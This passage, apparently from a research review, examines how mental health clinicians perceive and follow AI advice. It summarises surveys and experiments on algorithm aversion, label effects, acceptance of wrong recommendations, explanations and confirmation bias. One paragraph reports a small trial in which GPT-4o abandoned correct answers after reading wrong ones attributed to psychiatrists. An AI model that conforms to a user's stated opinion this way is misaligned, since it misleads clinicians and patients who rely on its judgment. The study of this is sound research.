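In a milder example from the American interviews, one psychiatrist thought AI might find subtypes of depression "that I'm not smart enough to discern", but doubted that a system would notice as well as a person when its own algorithm was failing a patient. The psychiatrist who asked "is my algorithm racist" was not the interviewee who spoke of shortsightedness. Stroud and colleagues asked structured questions about the benefits and risks of each tool, and nearly anyone will name some of each when prompted. Their study is therefore good evidence of which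 hopes and fears occur to doctors, but weaker evidence of how strongly any one doctor holds them.

### Which tasks clinicians would hand over

Clinicians' willingness to use AI varies a good deal by task. Stephenson and colleagues asked which uses looked promising over the next two years. Fifty-three percent said yes to billing and coding, 38% to documentation, 28% to support with diagnosis, and 11% to chatbots working without a clinician. Most (59%) were uncomfortable using AI tools to help with assessment and treatment planning.

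Discomfort was much less common among people who already used AI. Ten of the 18 users were comfortable with it for assessment and planning, compared with seven of the 43 non-users. Experience may have reassured them, or they may have started using AI because they were already comfortable with it.

Professionals in other samples were more positive about using AI in clinical decisions, though they ranked its uses in a similar order. In *Weighing Costs and Benefits of Delay*, a study of 57 professionals who work with young people, 92% agreed that AI would improve efficiency and 58% that it would be useful in clinical decision-making. Hudson and colleagues found that clinicians were most accepting of administrative uses and more cautious about diagnosis, treatment decisions and crisis response. Clinicians saw documentation as fairly low risk.

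The hope for objectivity therefore mainly concerns assessment, where many clinicians are reluctant to use AI. The Danish psychologists would use it for only part of the task, letting the model send clear cases on to an interview but not make a diagnosis. One said it was acceptable as long as it "confirms and does not reject". A colleague pointed out that even this could do harm, because a patient might open up for an hour only to hear that the clinic can't help, for a reason already stated in the application.

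All five professionals wished the prototype had used the patient's own words. One explained that a patient's scores can suggest straightforward depression when the text shows that the person has applied for the wrong service. A Swedish nurse thought that text had limits too, because patients at risk of suicide do not always write that they want to die, and someone has to "read between the lines".

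### A question the surveys leave out

None of these studies asked clinicians directly whether AI is more objective than they are, and such a survey is hard to find. The closest is probably *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* (Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 585 clinicians, mostly in the United Kingdom, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, and asked them to compare their own accuracy with that of peers who use other methods, including AI. But a psychologist might expect to be right more often than the software and still consider it less prejudiced.

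Questions about trust can be even less relevant to whether clinicians see AI as objective. *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI* measured psychiatrists' "trust" in the future role of AI by asking whether AI will become an important part of mental health care. The average answer was 3.92 out of 5, but psychiatrists could agree with that prediction even if they dread it.

| Study | Nearest question or statement | What the answer measures |
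|---|---|---|
| Auf and colleagues | Attitudes to AI as support for clinical decisions | Whatever the interviewee brings up |
| Stroud and colleagues | "What do you think the benefits of this tool could be?" | Hopes for a tool in an invented case |
| Kelly and colleagues | Any concerns about the AI "being biased or missing certain patient subtleties" | Worry about the model, with no comparison to a person |
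| Stephenson and colleagues | "Hidden bias", on a list of concerns | Worry about AI in general |
| Saini and colleagues | "AI may introduce bias in diagnosis or decision-making" | Belief that bias is possible |
| Navandi and colleagues | Own accuracy compared with peers who use other methods, including AI | Confidence in one's own accuracy |

The missing comparison matters because someone can agree that "AI may introduce bias" and still think people are more biased. That person would count as worried in the survey by Saini and colleagues, but might defer to the software because they consider it fairer. In a better survey, researchers would name a tool and a task, then ask respondents separately whether the tool is more consistent than they are, less swayed by feelings about the patient, and more often right. They could also ask which is more likely to be wrong when the tool and the respondent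 disagree.

### Stated caution and actual review

These samples are small, self-selected, or both. Auf and colleagues asked participants to recommend others. Stroud and colleagues interviewed the 29% of invited doctors who agreed. Stephenson and colleagues recruited partly through mailing lists connected with OPTT, a digital mental health company that two of them co-founded. Enthusiasts and opponents both have reasons to answer a survey about AI, so it is hard to tell in which direction self-selection biases the results.

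Many respondents had also never used the AI they were judging. In *AI for mental health*, a study with 45 survey responses and eight interviews, 44% of the clinicians surveyed had no formal knowledge of AI, and none of the interviewees had used an AI tool. Stephenson and colleagues deliberately left "AI" undefined, so one respondent may have been thinking of a billing program and another of a chatbot therapist. These opinions could change quickly once a service installs a particular tool.

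Clinicians can describe their attitudes toward AI accurately and still may not work in line with them. They know that responsible professionals are expected to say AI needs human oversight, and saying so to an interviewer takes far less effort than checking the AI's advice. In other branches of medicine, what people say about AI has been a poor predictor of whether they follow its advice.

In the Danish interviews, the psychologists used the model while they talked. One was undecided about whether an invented patient had depression or social anxiety, and adopted the model's prediction. Later in the session, though, the same psychologist said that the model thinks like a screener but not like a clinician, and would not trust it to make a diagnosis.

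## Experiments that give the same advice under an AI or a human label

Unlike interviews, an experiment can show whether the Danish psychologist who adopted the model's prediction would have accepted the same suggestion from a colleague. Researchers give participants identically worded advice, randomly telling some that it came from AI and others that it came from a person, and compare their responses. Because only the label differs, a difference too large to be chance must come from what participants believe about the source.

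Suppose 100 nurses read Denise's file along with the recommendation "routine". Half believe it came from triage software, and half believe it came from a fellow nurse. If 30 nurses in the software group accept it and only 20 in the other group do, the software label has probably made acceptance more likely. To find out whether the label also affects how well nurses judge advice, researchers have to include both right and wrong recommendations. If nurses accept more of both under the software label, they have become more willing to accept advice whether or not it is right. If they accept more of only the wrong ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

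### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known research on distrust of algorithms used a different design. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first, 361 people used business students' application files to predict how well the students had done. Beforehand, some had watched the model make 15 predictions and seen the correct answers, some had made 15 predictions themselves, some had done both, and some neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

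People who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and a person make predictions saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but seeing a person's mistakes significantly lowered confidence in the person in only one, even though those mistakes were usually larger.

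The model's forecasts differed from the person's, so these studies don't isolate the effect of a label. They show how people react after seeing a machine err. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. Mental health clinicians may often be in the same position as those participants, because they rarely find out whether a risk score or a diagnosis was wrong.

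Logg and colleagues gave identical advice under both labels. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The estimate, one pound below the true weight, was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully credit it either to other people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate when it was credited to the algorithm, and 30% when it was credited to other people (weights of advice of 0.45 and 0.30).

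A later experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in US national security. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union by July 2017. As before, the public relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on advice under either label, so their reluctance to use the algorithm looks more like confidence in their own opinion than dislike of machines. But 67 of the 70 were men, and they were older on average than the public sample, so expertise may not be the only reason the groups differed.

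### Psychiatrists and the case of Jane Smith

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) reports the fullest label experiment in mental health care. Of its 83 participants, 48 were residents (doctors training as psychiatrists) and 69 came from one large Canadian hospital. They read about four outpatient visits by Jane Smith, an invented patient with moderate depression and social anxiety disorder. For each visit, they saw the full clinical note, then a dashboard with a summary of the note and a treatment recommendation. Forty-two believed AI had generated the summaries and recommendations, and 41 believed Jane's treating psychiatrist had written them.

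The researchers varied the quality of the advice from visit to visit:

| Visit | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right: continue the current medication |
| 2 | Right | Wrong: lower the dose, although Jane is still improving on it |
| 3 | Wrong: omits side effects and major stresses in Jane's life | Right: prescribe something for the side effects |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each recommendation and how confident they were that it was right for Jane. They also rated each summary's accuracy and usefulness, how much of the important information it captured, and how confident they would feel using it.

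In Maslej and colleagues' experiment, psychiatrists rated the advice less favourably when they thought it came from AI. The researchers had expected the reverse, because earlier studies had found that clinicians viewed such tools favourably.

| | Credited to the psychiatrist | Credited to AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 3.61 | 3.13 | 0.48 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1.86 | 1.75 | 0.11 |
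| Gap between correct and wrong | 1.75 | 1.38 | 0.37 |

The difference between the labels was statistically significant for correct recommendations but not for wrong ones. A direct comparison of these two differences fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079), so the pattern may be partly due to chance and does not establish that the label matters only when the advice is good.

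If the pattern is real, it weakens the hope that scepticism about AI will protect patients from bad advice. These psychiatrists disliked the bad recommendations about equally under both labels and applied most of their extra scepticism about AI to the good ones. As a result, their ratings separated good advice from bad slightly less well when they thought AI had produced it. However, the bad recommendations had little room to score any lower, because few psychiatrists would endorse lowering the dose of a drug that is working, whoever suggests it. A subtler mistake might have produced a different result.

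Participants found errors harder to spot in summaries than in recommendations. Across both labels, correct summaries scored an average of 3.60 and wrong ones 2.95. That gap of 0.65 compares with 1.57 for recommendations. Although the psychiatrists could read the full note, they gave middling scores to summaries that left out what mattered most. This is worrying because clinicians now see far more AI-written notes than AI treatment recommendations. Summaries also scored higher when participants credited them to the psychiatrist (3.48) than to AI (3.07), and this difference was about the same for correct and wrong summaries.

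The preference was strong when participants rated how useful a summary was, smaller when they rated its accuracy, and not significant when they rated how much of the important information it captured. Readers can judge usefulness on instinct, but they have to go back to the note to judge what is missing. Maslej and colleagues suggest that participants relied on mental shortcuts about AI when a question didn't make them look closely, which would be the negative version of the machine heuristic. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison of the separate ratings was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of tests.

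Familiarity with the patient could explain the whole preference more simply. The human in the experiment was Jane's own psychiatrist, who had presumably seen her at all four visits, while the AI had only data about her. Someone who thinks people and machines reason equally well should still prefer the adviser who has met the patient. The experiment can't separate a preference for humans from a preference for people who know Jane. A third label, such as "a psychiatrist who has read the notes but never met her", would have helped distinguish the two.

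Participants may also have been reluctant to criticise a colleague. To test for this, the researchers checked whether residents, who have more reason to be polite, showed a stronger preference than senior staff. The residents didn't, but the comparison was too small to rule out politeness.

As in the surveys, none of the questions were about objectivity. The psychiatrists also did not have to prescribe anything, so the experiment measured how they rate advice, not whether they would follow it.

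### Rating the advice lower and following it anyway

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, all in the United States or Canada, to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. About half the physicians believed this advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the rest believed it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist.

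These labels were better matched than those for Jane Smith. Both advisers were described as having a track record "on par with experts in the field", and neither description suggested that the adviser had met the patients. Human experts had in fact prepared all of the advice. Each physician received wrong advice on two of the eight cases, chosen at random.

Radiologists, the physicians who knew most about X-rays, rated the advice about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from Dr. Johnson rather than an AI. The rating combined how far they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The other doctors also rated the advice higher when they thought it came from Dr. Johnson, but the difference was smaller and could easily be chance.

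The label made no significant difference to the diagnosis in either group. Wrong advice often led doctors to a wrong diagnosis under both labels. Among radiologists, 28% accepted both of the wrong diagnoses they were offered and 28% rejected both. The other 44% must have accepted one, so radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses overall. By the same calculation, the doctors in internal and emergency medicine accepted about 62%.

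Some of those errors might have happened without the advice, but the experiment can't show how many because it had no group that read the X-rays unaided. The results are also uncertain enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the label. Still, many doctors accepted wrong advice from either source, including radiologists, who as a group had rated the AI's advice lower.

A clinician can easily trust software less than a colleague and still be misled by it. Suppose Owen thinks, correctly, that Denise has a 30% chance of a crisis. He gives a colleague's advice a weight of 0.5 and the software's a weight of 0.4. If a colleague tells him 10%, he settles on 20%. If the software tells him 10%, he settles on 22%. Owen is showing algorithm aversion, and would truthfully say in a survey that he trusts his colleague more, but that comparison doesn't measure how much the software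 changes his estimate. It has still moved him 8 percentage points in the wrong direction, only 2 fewer than the colleague would have.

Gaube and colleagues offer several other explanations. The half-point difference may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or the physicians may have given the ratings they thought were expected. The advice may also have anchored them, since a doctor who has just read "collapsed lung" tends to look for signs of one. Effort could also have contributed. Physicians only had to choose "yes" to accept a diagnosis but had to supply another one to reject it, much as Owen has to type a reason when he overrides the triage software.

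The timing of the advice could explain why these physicians followed it so often while the national security professionals mostly ignored theirs. The professionals gave their own estimate before seeing any advice, so they already had an opinion to defend. The physicians saw the suggested diagnosis alongside the X-ray. The tasks and the people were too different for this comparison to prove much, but it suggests that the timing of advice could matter more than whether it is labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

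*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations. This is compatible with the X-ray results, because a sceptical doctor may accept less advice than an enthusiastic one and still accept too much. Something similar may happen in psychiatry. Maslej and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which psychiatrists rated wrong antidepressant recommendations as less useful but chose treatments less accurately after seeing them.

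### Newer studies with text written by language models

Clinicians' preferences could well have changed since 2023. Most of the psychiatrists who read about Jane Smith knew little or nothing about AI methods, and many clinicians now use a chatbot every week. But it is hard to find a newer experiment that randomly labels advice as AI or human and has therapists or psychiatrists judge it. Most recent studies instead ask clinicians which of two texts is better, one by a language model and one by a person, without telling them who wrote which. This design compares the writing itself, but a label experiment is needed to test clinicians' beliefs about the writer.

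Language models have done well when therapists rated their responses without knowing the source. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 23 licensed US therapists rated answers to questions from a public advice site, some written by other therapists and some by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They generally rated the models' answers higher, including on whether they were professionally acceptable, though many of the differences would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. In *Human-Human vs Human-AI Therapy*, 63 therapists read transcripts of therapy conversations with either a human therapist or the chatbot Pi. They rated the chatbot's transcripts higher on average and identified the source correctly only 53.9% of the time.

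The therapists were much less favorable when the question mentioned AI. Wang and colleagues then asked whether they would recommend language models to patients. About a quarter would do so for general information about mental health, but 70% said they were "extremely unlikely" to recommend one for the kind of advice that a therapy session provides. This isn't necessarily prejudice, since a therapist can admire a single answer and still worry about what the same chatbot might tell a suicidal patient.

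*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to a label experiment. GPT-4 answered readers' letters from a Swedish newspaper's advice column, and 43 clinicians, nearly all psychologists, rated its replies and the published ones without knowing who had written them. They guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, which is no better than chance.

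| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Really by AI | Really by an expert | Believed to be by AI | Believed to be by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |

GPT-4's replies scored at least as well as the experts' replies, but clinicians gave far lower scores to the replies they believed were written by AI. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts. The low opinion could equally have come before the guess, since a psychologist who finds a reply cold may conclude that a machine wrote it. Only random assignment of the labels can distinguish between these explanations, and here the clinicians guessed who wrote each reply. The 1.7-point gap in empathy scores is therefore probably not the size of the effect that a real label would have.

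A newer study gives some reason to think that the real effect is smaller. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), 54 clinicians rated replies to invented patients in an online therapy programme in autumn 2025. Psychologists wrote half the replies, and Llama 3.1, an open model released in 2024, wrote the rest. The clinicians knew that some replies were by AI, and correctly identified 63% of those and 79% of the human ones. Yet they gave the two kinds almost identical scores for overall quality, 4.00 for the model and 3.96 for the psychologists. If suspecting AI had lowered their ratings as much as the Swedish figures imply, the model's replies should have scored lower, unless they were good enough to make up for it. Several clinicians did complain that the model's replies were generic and sometimes too empathetic.

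The AI label still lowers ratings among the general public. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), about 1,050 people rated medical advice that was randomly labeled as coming from a human, from AI, or from a human working with AI. They rated it as less empathetic and less reliable under both labels that mentioned AI, though the effects were small (around 0.3 standard deviations). In an experiment from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), AI wrote every message. People also found these messages more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written, but less so the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them.

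In the medical advice experiment, advice labeled as coming from both an AI and a human was rated no higher than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone. Clinicians increasingly read notes and letters that software drafted and a colleague signed. They may rate these lower too, and may still act on the contents, as the radiologists did.

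## Experiments in which mental health clinicians receive wrong AI advice

The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. An experimenter who wants to include similar mistakes in mental health advice must first decide what counts as a mistake. Experimenters usually ask a panel of experts, so "wrong" advice in these experiments means advice that the panel rejected.

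Few experiments of this kind exist in mental health. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies and lists only one that recruited "mental health professionals", although the physicians in other studies may include some psychiatrists. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings.

### Choosing an antidepressant

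The most informative experiment is still one from 2019. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose drugs for five invented patients with depression. Each description gave the patient's age and job, how long the depression had lasted, one drug that had already failed, one medical reason to avoid certain drugs, and one irrelevant detail that looked like such a reason.

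Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios in random order. Five, one for each patient, came without a recommendation and showed how well the clinicians did alone. The other 12 reused the same patients under new names and ages, and added recommendations that the researchers had made up, eight right and four wrong. Each recommendation was presented as coming from a different machine-learning model (software that learns patterns from past patients' data), so that the clinicians would not form a general view of how reliable the tool was.

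To score the answers, five academic experts in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient. The best choices scored 1, fair ones 0.5 and poor ones 0, and when the experts disagreed, the most common rating counted. Each recommendation listed five drugs. The top drug was rated 1 in right recommendations and 0 in wrong ones, such as venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had damaged the heart. The other four drugs were reasonable in both cases, so a clinician who distrusted a wrong top suggestion could choose a better one from the same list.

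| | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Confidence (1 to 5) | Helpfulness of the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 | 3.67 | |
| Right advice | 0.384 | 3.65 | 3.52 |
| Wrong advice | 0.299 | 3.62 | 3.40 |
| All scenarios with advice | 0.356 | | |
| The tool alone | 0.667 | | |

A score of 0.36 could come from 20 best choices, 32 fair ones and 48 poor ones in every 100, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. A score of 0.36 is low for experienced prescribers, but it measures agreement with five academics from the north-eastern United States, and other experts might have marked the answers differently.

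Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 0.058, which was statistically significant. Right advice raised it by 0.027, which could be due to chance. Overall, the clinicians did no better with the tool than without it, and far worse than if they had followed its advice every time.

So the clinicians ignored most of the right advice and still followed some of the wrong advice. As a rough estimate, they copied right advice about 4% of the time (0.027 out of a possible gain of 0.643) and wrong advice about 16% of the time (0.058 out of a possible loss of 0.357). This assumes that clinicians either kept their own choice or copied the tool's, and were no more likely to copy it when their own choice was poor. Much of the difference may be due to chance, but the figures contain no sign that clinicians were filtering the advice, which would have made the first percentage larger than the second.

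The clinicians felt about as sure of their choices after wrong advice as they did alone. This may be the most worrying result for oversight, because a clinician who feels unsure after reading a recommendation might look something up or ask a colleague. They did rate the wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful, so some of them must have noticed a problem. The psychiatrists who read about Jane Smith distinguished much more sharply between good and bad recommendations, but they only had to rate the advice.

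### How often the advice would have to be right

A service considering such a tool would want to know how accurate it has to be before it helps. The averages give a rough answer. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, the tool breaks even when the gains from right advice equal the losses from wrong advice:

p × 0.027 = (1 − p) × 0.058,

which gives p = 0.058 ÷ 0.085, or about 68%. The simulated tool was right 67% of the time, almost exactly at the break-even point, which is why its good and bad effects cancelled out.

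The 68% is very uncertain because the gain from right advice may be zero. If it is, even a perfectly accurate tool would not improve these clinicians' choices on average, and a tool that was sometimes wrong would make them worse. The results are also compatible with a gain of around 0.057, in which case the tool would have to be right only about half the time. The estimate of the loss from wrong advice is uncertain too.

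The calculation also weights lost and gained points equally. Giving venlafaxine to someone with heart disease may do more harm than moving another patient from a fair drug to the best one does good. If so, the tool would need to be right more often.

A more accurate tool would not help much either if clinicians responded to it in the same way. At 90% accuracy, the same averages imply an improvement of less than 0.02. Clinicians would probably follow a tool more often once they learned that it was usually right, so they would gain more from its good advice but be more likely to miss each of its remaining mistakes. Someone who always copied the 90% tool would score 0.9 in this experiment, more than twice what the clinicians scored alone, and would catch none of its errors. That might be better for the average patient, but the clinician would no longer be reviewing the advice, and a service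 that kept the clinician in place to protect patients in the remaining 10% of cases would not get that protection.

### Explanations for wrong advice

Developers often hope an explanation will help clinicians see when the software is wrong. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by showing each kind of recommendation with one of three explanations or none.

| What accompanied the recommendation | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice |
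|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A placebo, saying only that the advice is based on diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history that contributed to the advice | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations made a detectable difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, clinicians were least accurate with the list of features, the only one of the four conditions in which they did significantly worse than when working alone. They reported an average confidence of 3.67 in that condition, the same as without any advice.

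A list of the features a model used may persuade because every item on it is true. If the list includes the patient's heart disease, a busy prescriber could easily assume that the drug is safe for the heart, although the list gives no reason to think so. McCradden and colleagues had the same worry about a risk score that lists "history of suicidality". A prescribing rule at least gives the clinician something to compare with the recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues similarly suggest that the feature lists were easy to read but contained too little information.

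The evidence for this ranking of the explanations is weak, however, because the uncertainty around each average is nearly as large as the gaps between the averages. The prescribing rules may be no better than the placebo. A safer conclusion is that none of these explanations reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice, and that clinicians can't tell from their own confidence whether an explanation has misled them.

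### The participants who knew about machine learning

Participants also rated their familiarity with machine learning. Those who were "not at all familiar" chose the tool's recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who were "extremely familiar" chose it 5% of the time. Accuracy fell as familiarity rose, so the more familiar participants do not seem to have been better at recognizing bad advice. They were also more confident in their choices, and rated the tool as more helpful even though they followed it less.

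Healthy scepticism doesn't explain that combination well. With 24 drugs to choose from, someone picking at random would match the tool about 4% of the time. A competent psychiatrist who ignored the tool should match it more often, because two-thirds of its recommendations were drugs the experts considered among the best. A 5% match rate looks more like guessing. And someone who clicked the highest point on every scale to finish quickly would be recorded as extremely familiar with machine learning, extremely confident and greatly helped by the tool.

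The recruitment method makes careless answers a real possibility. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and word of mouth on August 17 and 18, 2019, partly with an advertisement on a Facebook page for continuing medical education, and gave each a $20 gift card. Open-link surveys that offer a reward tend to attract some people who rush and occasionally people who lie about their profession. The researchers excluded people who lacked prescribing experience, gave no specialty or lived outside the United States, but these criteria would not screen out someone who clicked at random.

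The share of self-described experts is also suspicious. In this sample, 45 of 220 clinicians (20%) called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. For *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 420 US primary care physicians in 2023, inviting them from a random sample of a national register. Only three (less than 1%) chose that answer. The gap is big, though the comparison isn't exact, because their questionnaire defined the answer as being able to explain the technology in detail, and psychiatrists may differ from family doctors.

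Careless answers could have produced the familiarity result, but they are unlikely to have produced the harm from wrong advice. People who choose drugs at random score about the same whatever the tool recommends, so they pull the averages for right advice, wrong advice and no advice closer together. If all 45 of the "extremely familiar" participants had chosen at random, the loss from wrong advice among the others would be about 0.073 instead of 0.058, and the gain from right advice about 0.034 instead of 0.027. The break-even point would stay at 68%, because both figures would grow in the same proportion. The familiarity finding is too uncertain to support a claim that teaching clinicians about AI would make them either safer or less safe as reviewers.

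### Doctors who judged the patient first

Jacobs and colleagues' participants saw the recommendation along with the patient, so it could shape their first impression. Ryan and colleagues instead asked primary care physicians for an initial judgment before showing them the recommendation. Primary care physicians are not mental health specialists, but in the United States they do much of the mental health screening, diagnosis and prescribing. They read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and said whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for a formal ADHD assessment. They then read about an AI tool called MedAssist, received a randomly assigned recommendation from it and made a final decision.

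| First judgment | MedAssist's recommendation | Physicians who changed their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | Treat or refer | 66.7% |
| Not a good candidate | Do not treat or refer | 18.2% |
| Good candidate | Do not treat or refer | 21.6% |
| Good candidate | Treat or refer | 4.5% |

Two-thirds of the physicians who had first judged against treatment went ahead with it after MedAssist recommended it. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because 18% of those who judged against treatment changed their minds even when MedAssist agreed with them. Some of these physicians had probably been undecided, since the first question used a five-point scale and the last required a yes or no. The difference of 48 percentage points between the two groups better measures the recommendation's effect, but it is imprecise. Most physicians thought the woman was a good candidate, so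 few had judged against treatment, and the width of the confidence interval suggests that only about 30 were in the group where two-thirds changed.

Advice against treatment had a much weaker effect, at 17 points. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians worry about liability if they decline treatment that the software has explicitly recommended. The experiment can't confirm this, because MedAssist also expressed more certainty when it recommended treatment than when it did not, and the physicians may have been responding to that difference.

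The experiment had no right answer, so physicians who changed their decision may have improved it or made it worse. But it does show that physicians report their own deference poorly. In the group where two-thirds changed their decision, only 27% said they would have decided differently without the tool. Some may have been undecided and thought they would have made the same decision anyway. Others may have been unaware of the tool's influence or unwilling to admit it. In any of these cases, a service that relied on its clinicians' own reports would underestimate how often the software swayed them.

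The same problem affects a later analysis of these 420 physicians. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, found that those with previous exposure to AI agreed more strongly that MedAssist's result had contributed to their decision, but did not express more trust in the tool. Experience with AI may make physicians rely on it more, or it may make them more willing to say that they do. The finding doesn't support the idea that people who know AI well disregard its advice.

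### Accepting the machine when it agrees

Mental health specialists may be less easily influenced by AI advice. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students patient descriptions, along with assessment and triage information from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the system's recommendation more when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their diagnosis. Bashkirova and Krpan describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

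These participants tended to doubt the machine when it disagreed with them, whereas people who regard a machine as more objective than themselves should doubt their own view at least a little. This complicates the worry about perceived objectivity, because a clinician might sincerely call the software unbiased and still doubt it whenever it contradicts them.

Trusting a source more when it agrees with you is often reasonable. Suppose a nurse and a triage tool each sort the same 100 referrals into urgent and routine. Each sorts 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The nurse could defer to the tool by always adopting its answer, or she could seek agreement by accepting its answer when it matches hers and otherwise keeping her own.

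| Who is right at first | Patients | Result if the nurse defers | Result if the nurse seeks agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | Right | Right |
| Only the nurse | 16 | Wrong | Right |
| Only the tool | 16 | Right | Wrong |
| Neither | 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

When a nurse and the tool agree, they are right about 64 of 68 patients (94%), so she has good reason to feel reassured. When they disagree, each is right half the time, but neither nurse treats the disagreement as a warning. Both nurses make 20 mistakes, mostly about different patients. If either had looked into the 32 disagreements and resolved each one correctly, she would have made only four mistakes.

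In an audit limited to the tool's 20 errors, the nurse who seeks agreement would look like an excellent reviewer because she corrects 16, while the nurse who defers corrects none. But the first nurse's patients are no better off than if the service had never bought the tool, since her final answers are the same as her initial ones. A service therefore has to look for deference in cases where the tool was wrong, and for agreement-seeking in cases where the tool was right and the clinician overruled it.

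The four patients whom both get wrong are the hardest to find, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Such shared mistakes will be more common if the tool learned from the records of clinicians like the nurse. Suppose each is still right about 80 patients, but they now make the same mistake about 15. They agree on 90 patients and are wrong about one in six of those. Even if every disagreement were resolved correctly, 15 mistakes would remain, and the nurse may be more confident in them than she would have been alone. Ryan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians became more confident in a diagnosis after AI confirmed it.

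In Denise's case, checking whether the software agreed with his own judgment would have worked well for Owen, who had seen how ill she looked and would have distrusted a label of "routine". A colleague who had only read her questionnaire would probably also have judged her case routine, and the software's label, based on the same questionnaire, would have confirmed that judgment.

Agreement-seeking does most harm where the software could correct a clinician's bias. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025) studied one such bias, in which a patient's history of trauma leads clinicians to overlook other conditions. They compared 232 mental health professionals with several language models on written cases, and the models generally showed less of the bias. The professionals did not see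 the models' answers. If they had, a clinician who had wrongly diagnosed a trauma disorder would have seen the model suggest obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the agreement-seeking that Bashkirova and Krpan describe would have made that suggestion easier to dismiss.

A clinician can also lead a chatbot to agree with them by stating an opinion first. *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* tested in September 2024 whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would judge a child's drawing of a house to indicate depression, ADHD or typical development. The model gave the expected answer in all ten trials when it saw no other answers, and in none of the ten when it first read five wrong answers attributed to psychiatrists. The test was tiny, the model is now old, and a drawing of a house is a doubtful basis for any diagnosis. But a clinician who types "this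 looks like depression to me, do you agree?" should probably give a "yes" less weight than they would if the tool had not been given their opinion.

### Newer tools and smaller samples

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that underlines sentences in a child's records, links each one to a diagnostic criterion for autism and suggests a conclusion. Showing the evidence in this way should make the program's mistakes easier to find. Twenty-one paediatric clinicians and trainees each read four real, anonymised cases, two with the program's help and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They were right 57% of the time with the program and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They felt somewhat more confident with the program, though this difference fell just short of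 statistical significance.

The program was wrong in only ten decisions. Trainees made four of these and got all four wrong, while clinicians who had finished their training got four of their six right. When the program was right, trainees did slightly better than trained clinicians, 69% against 56%. Leroy and colleagues conclude that experience protects clinicians from wrong advice but can also make them dismiss good advice. This fits what Bashkirova and Krpan found among people who claimed more expertise. But if just two trainees had decided differently, the gap between the groups on wrong advice would have been much smaller, and the cases the program got wrong may also have been difficult for people.

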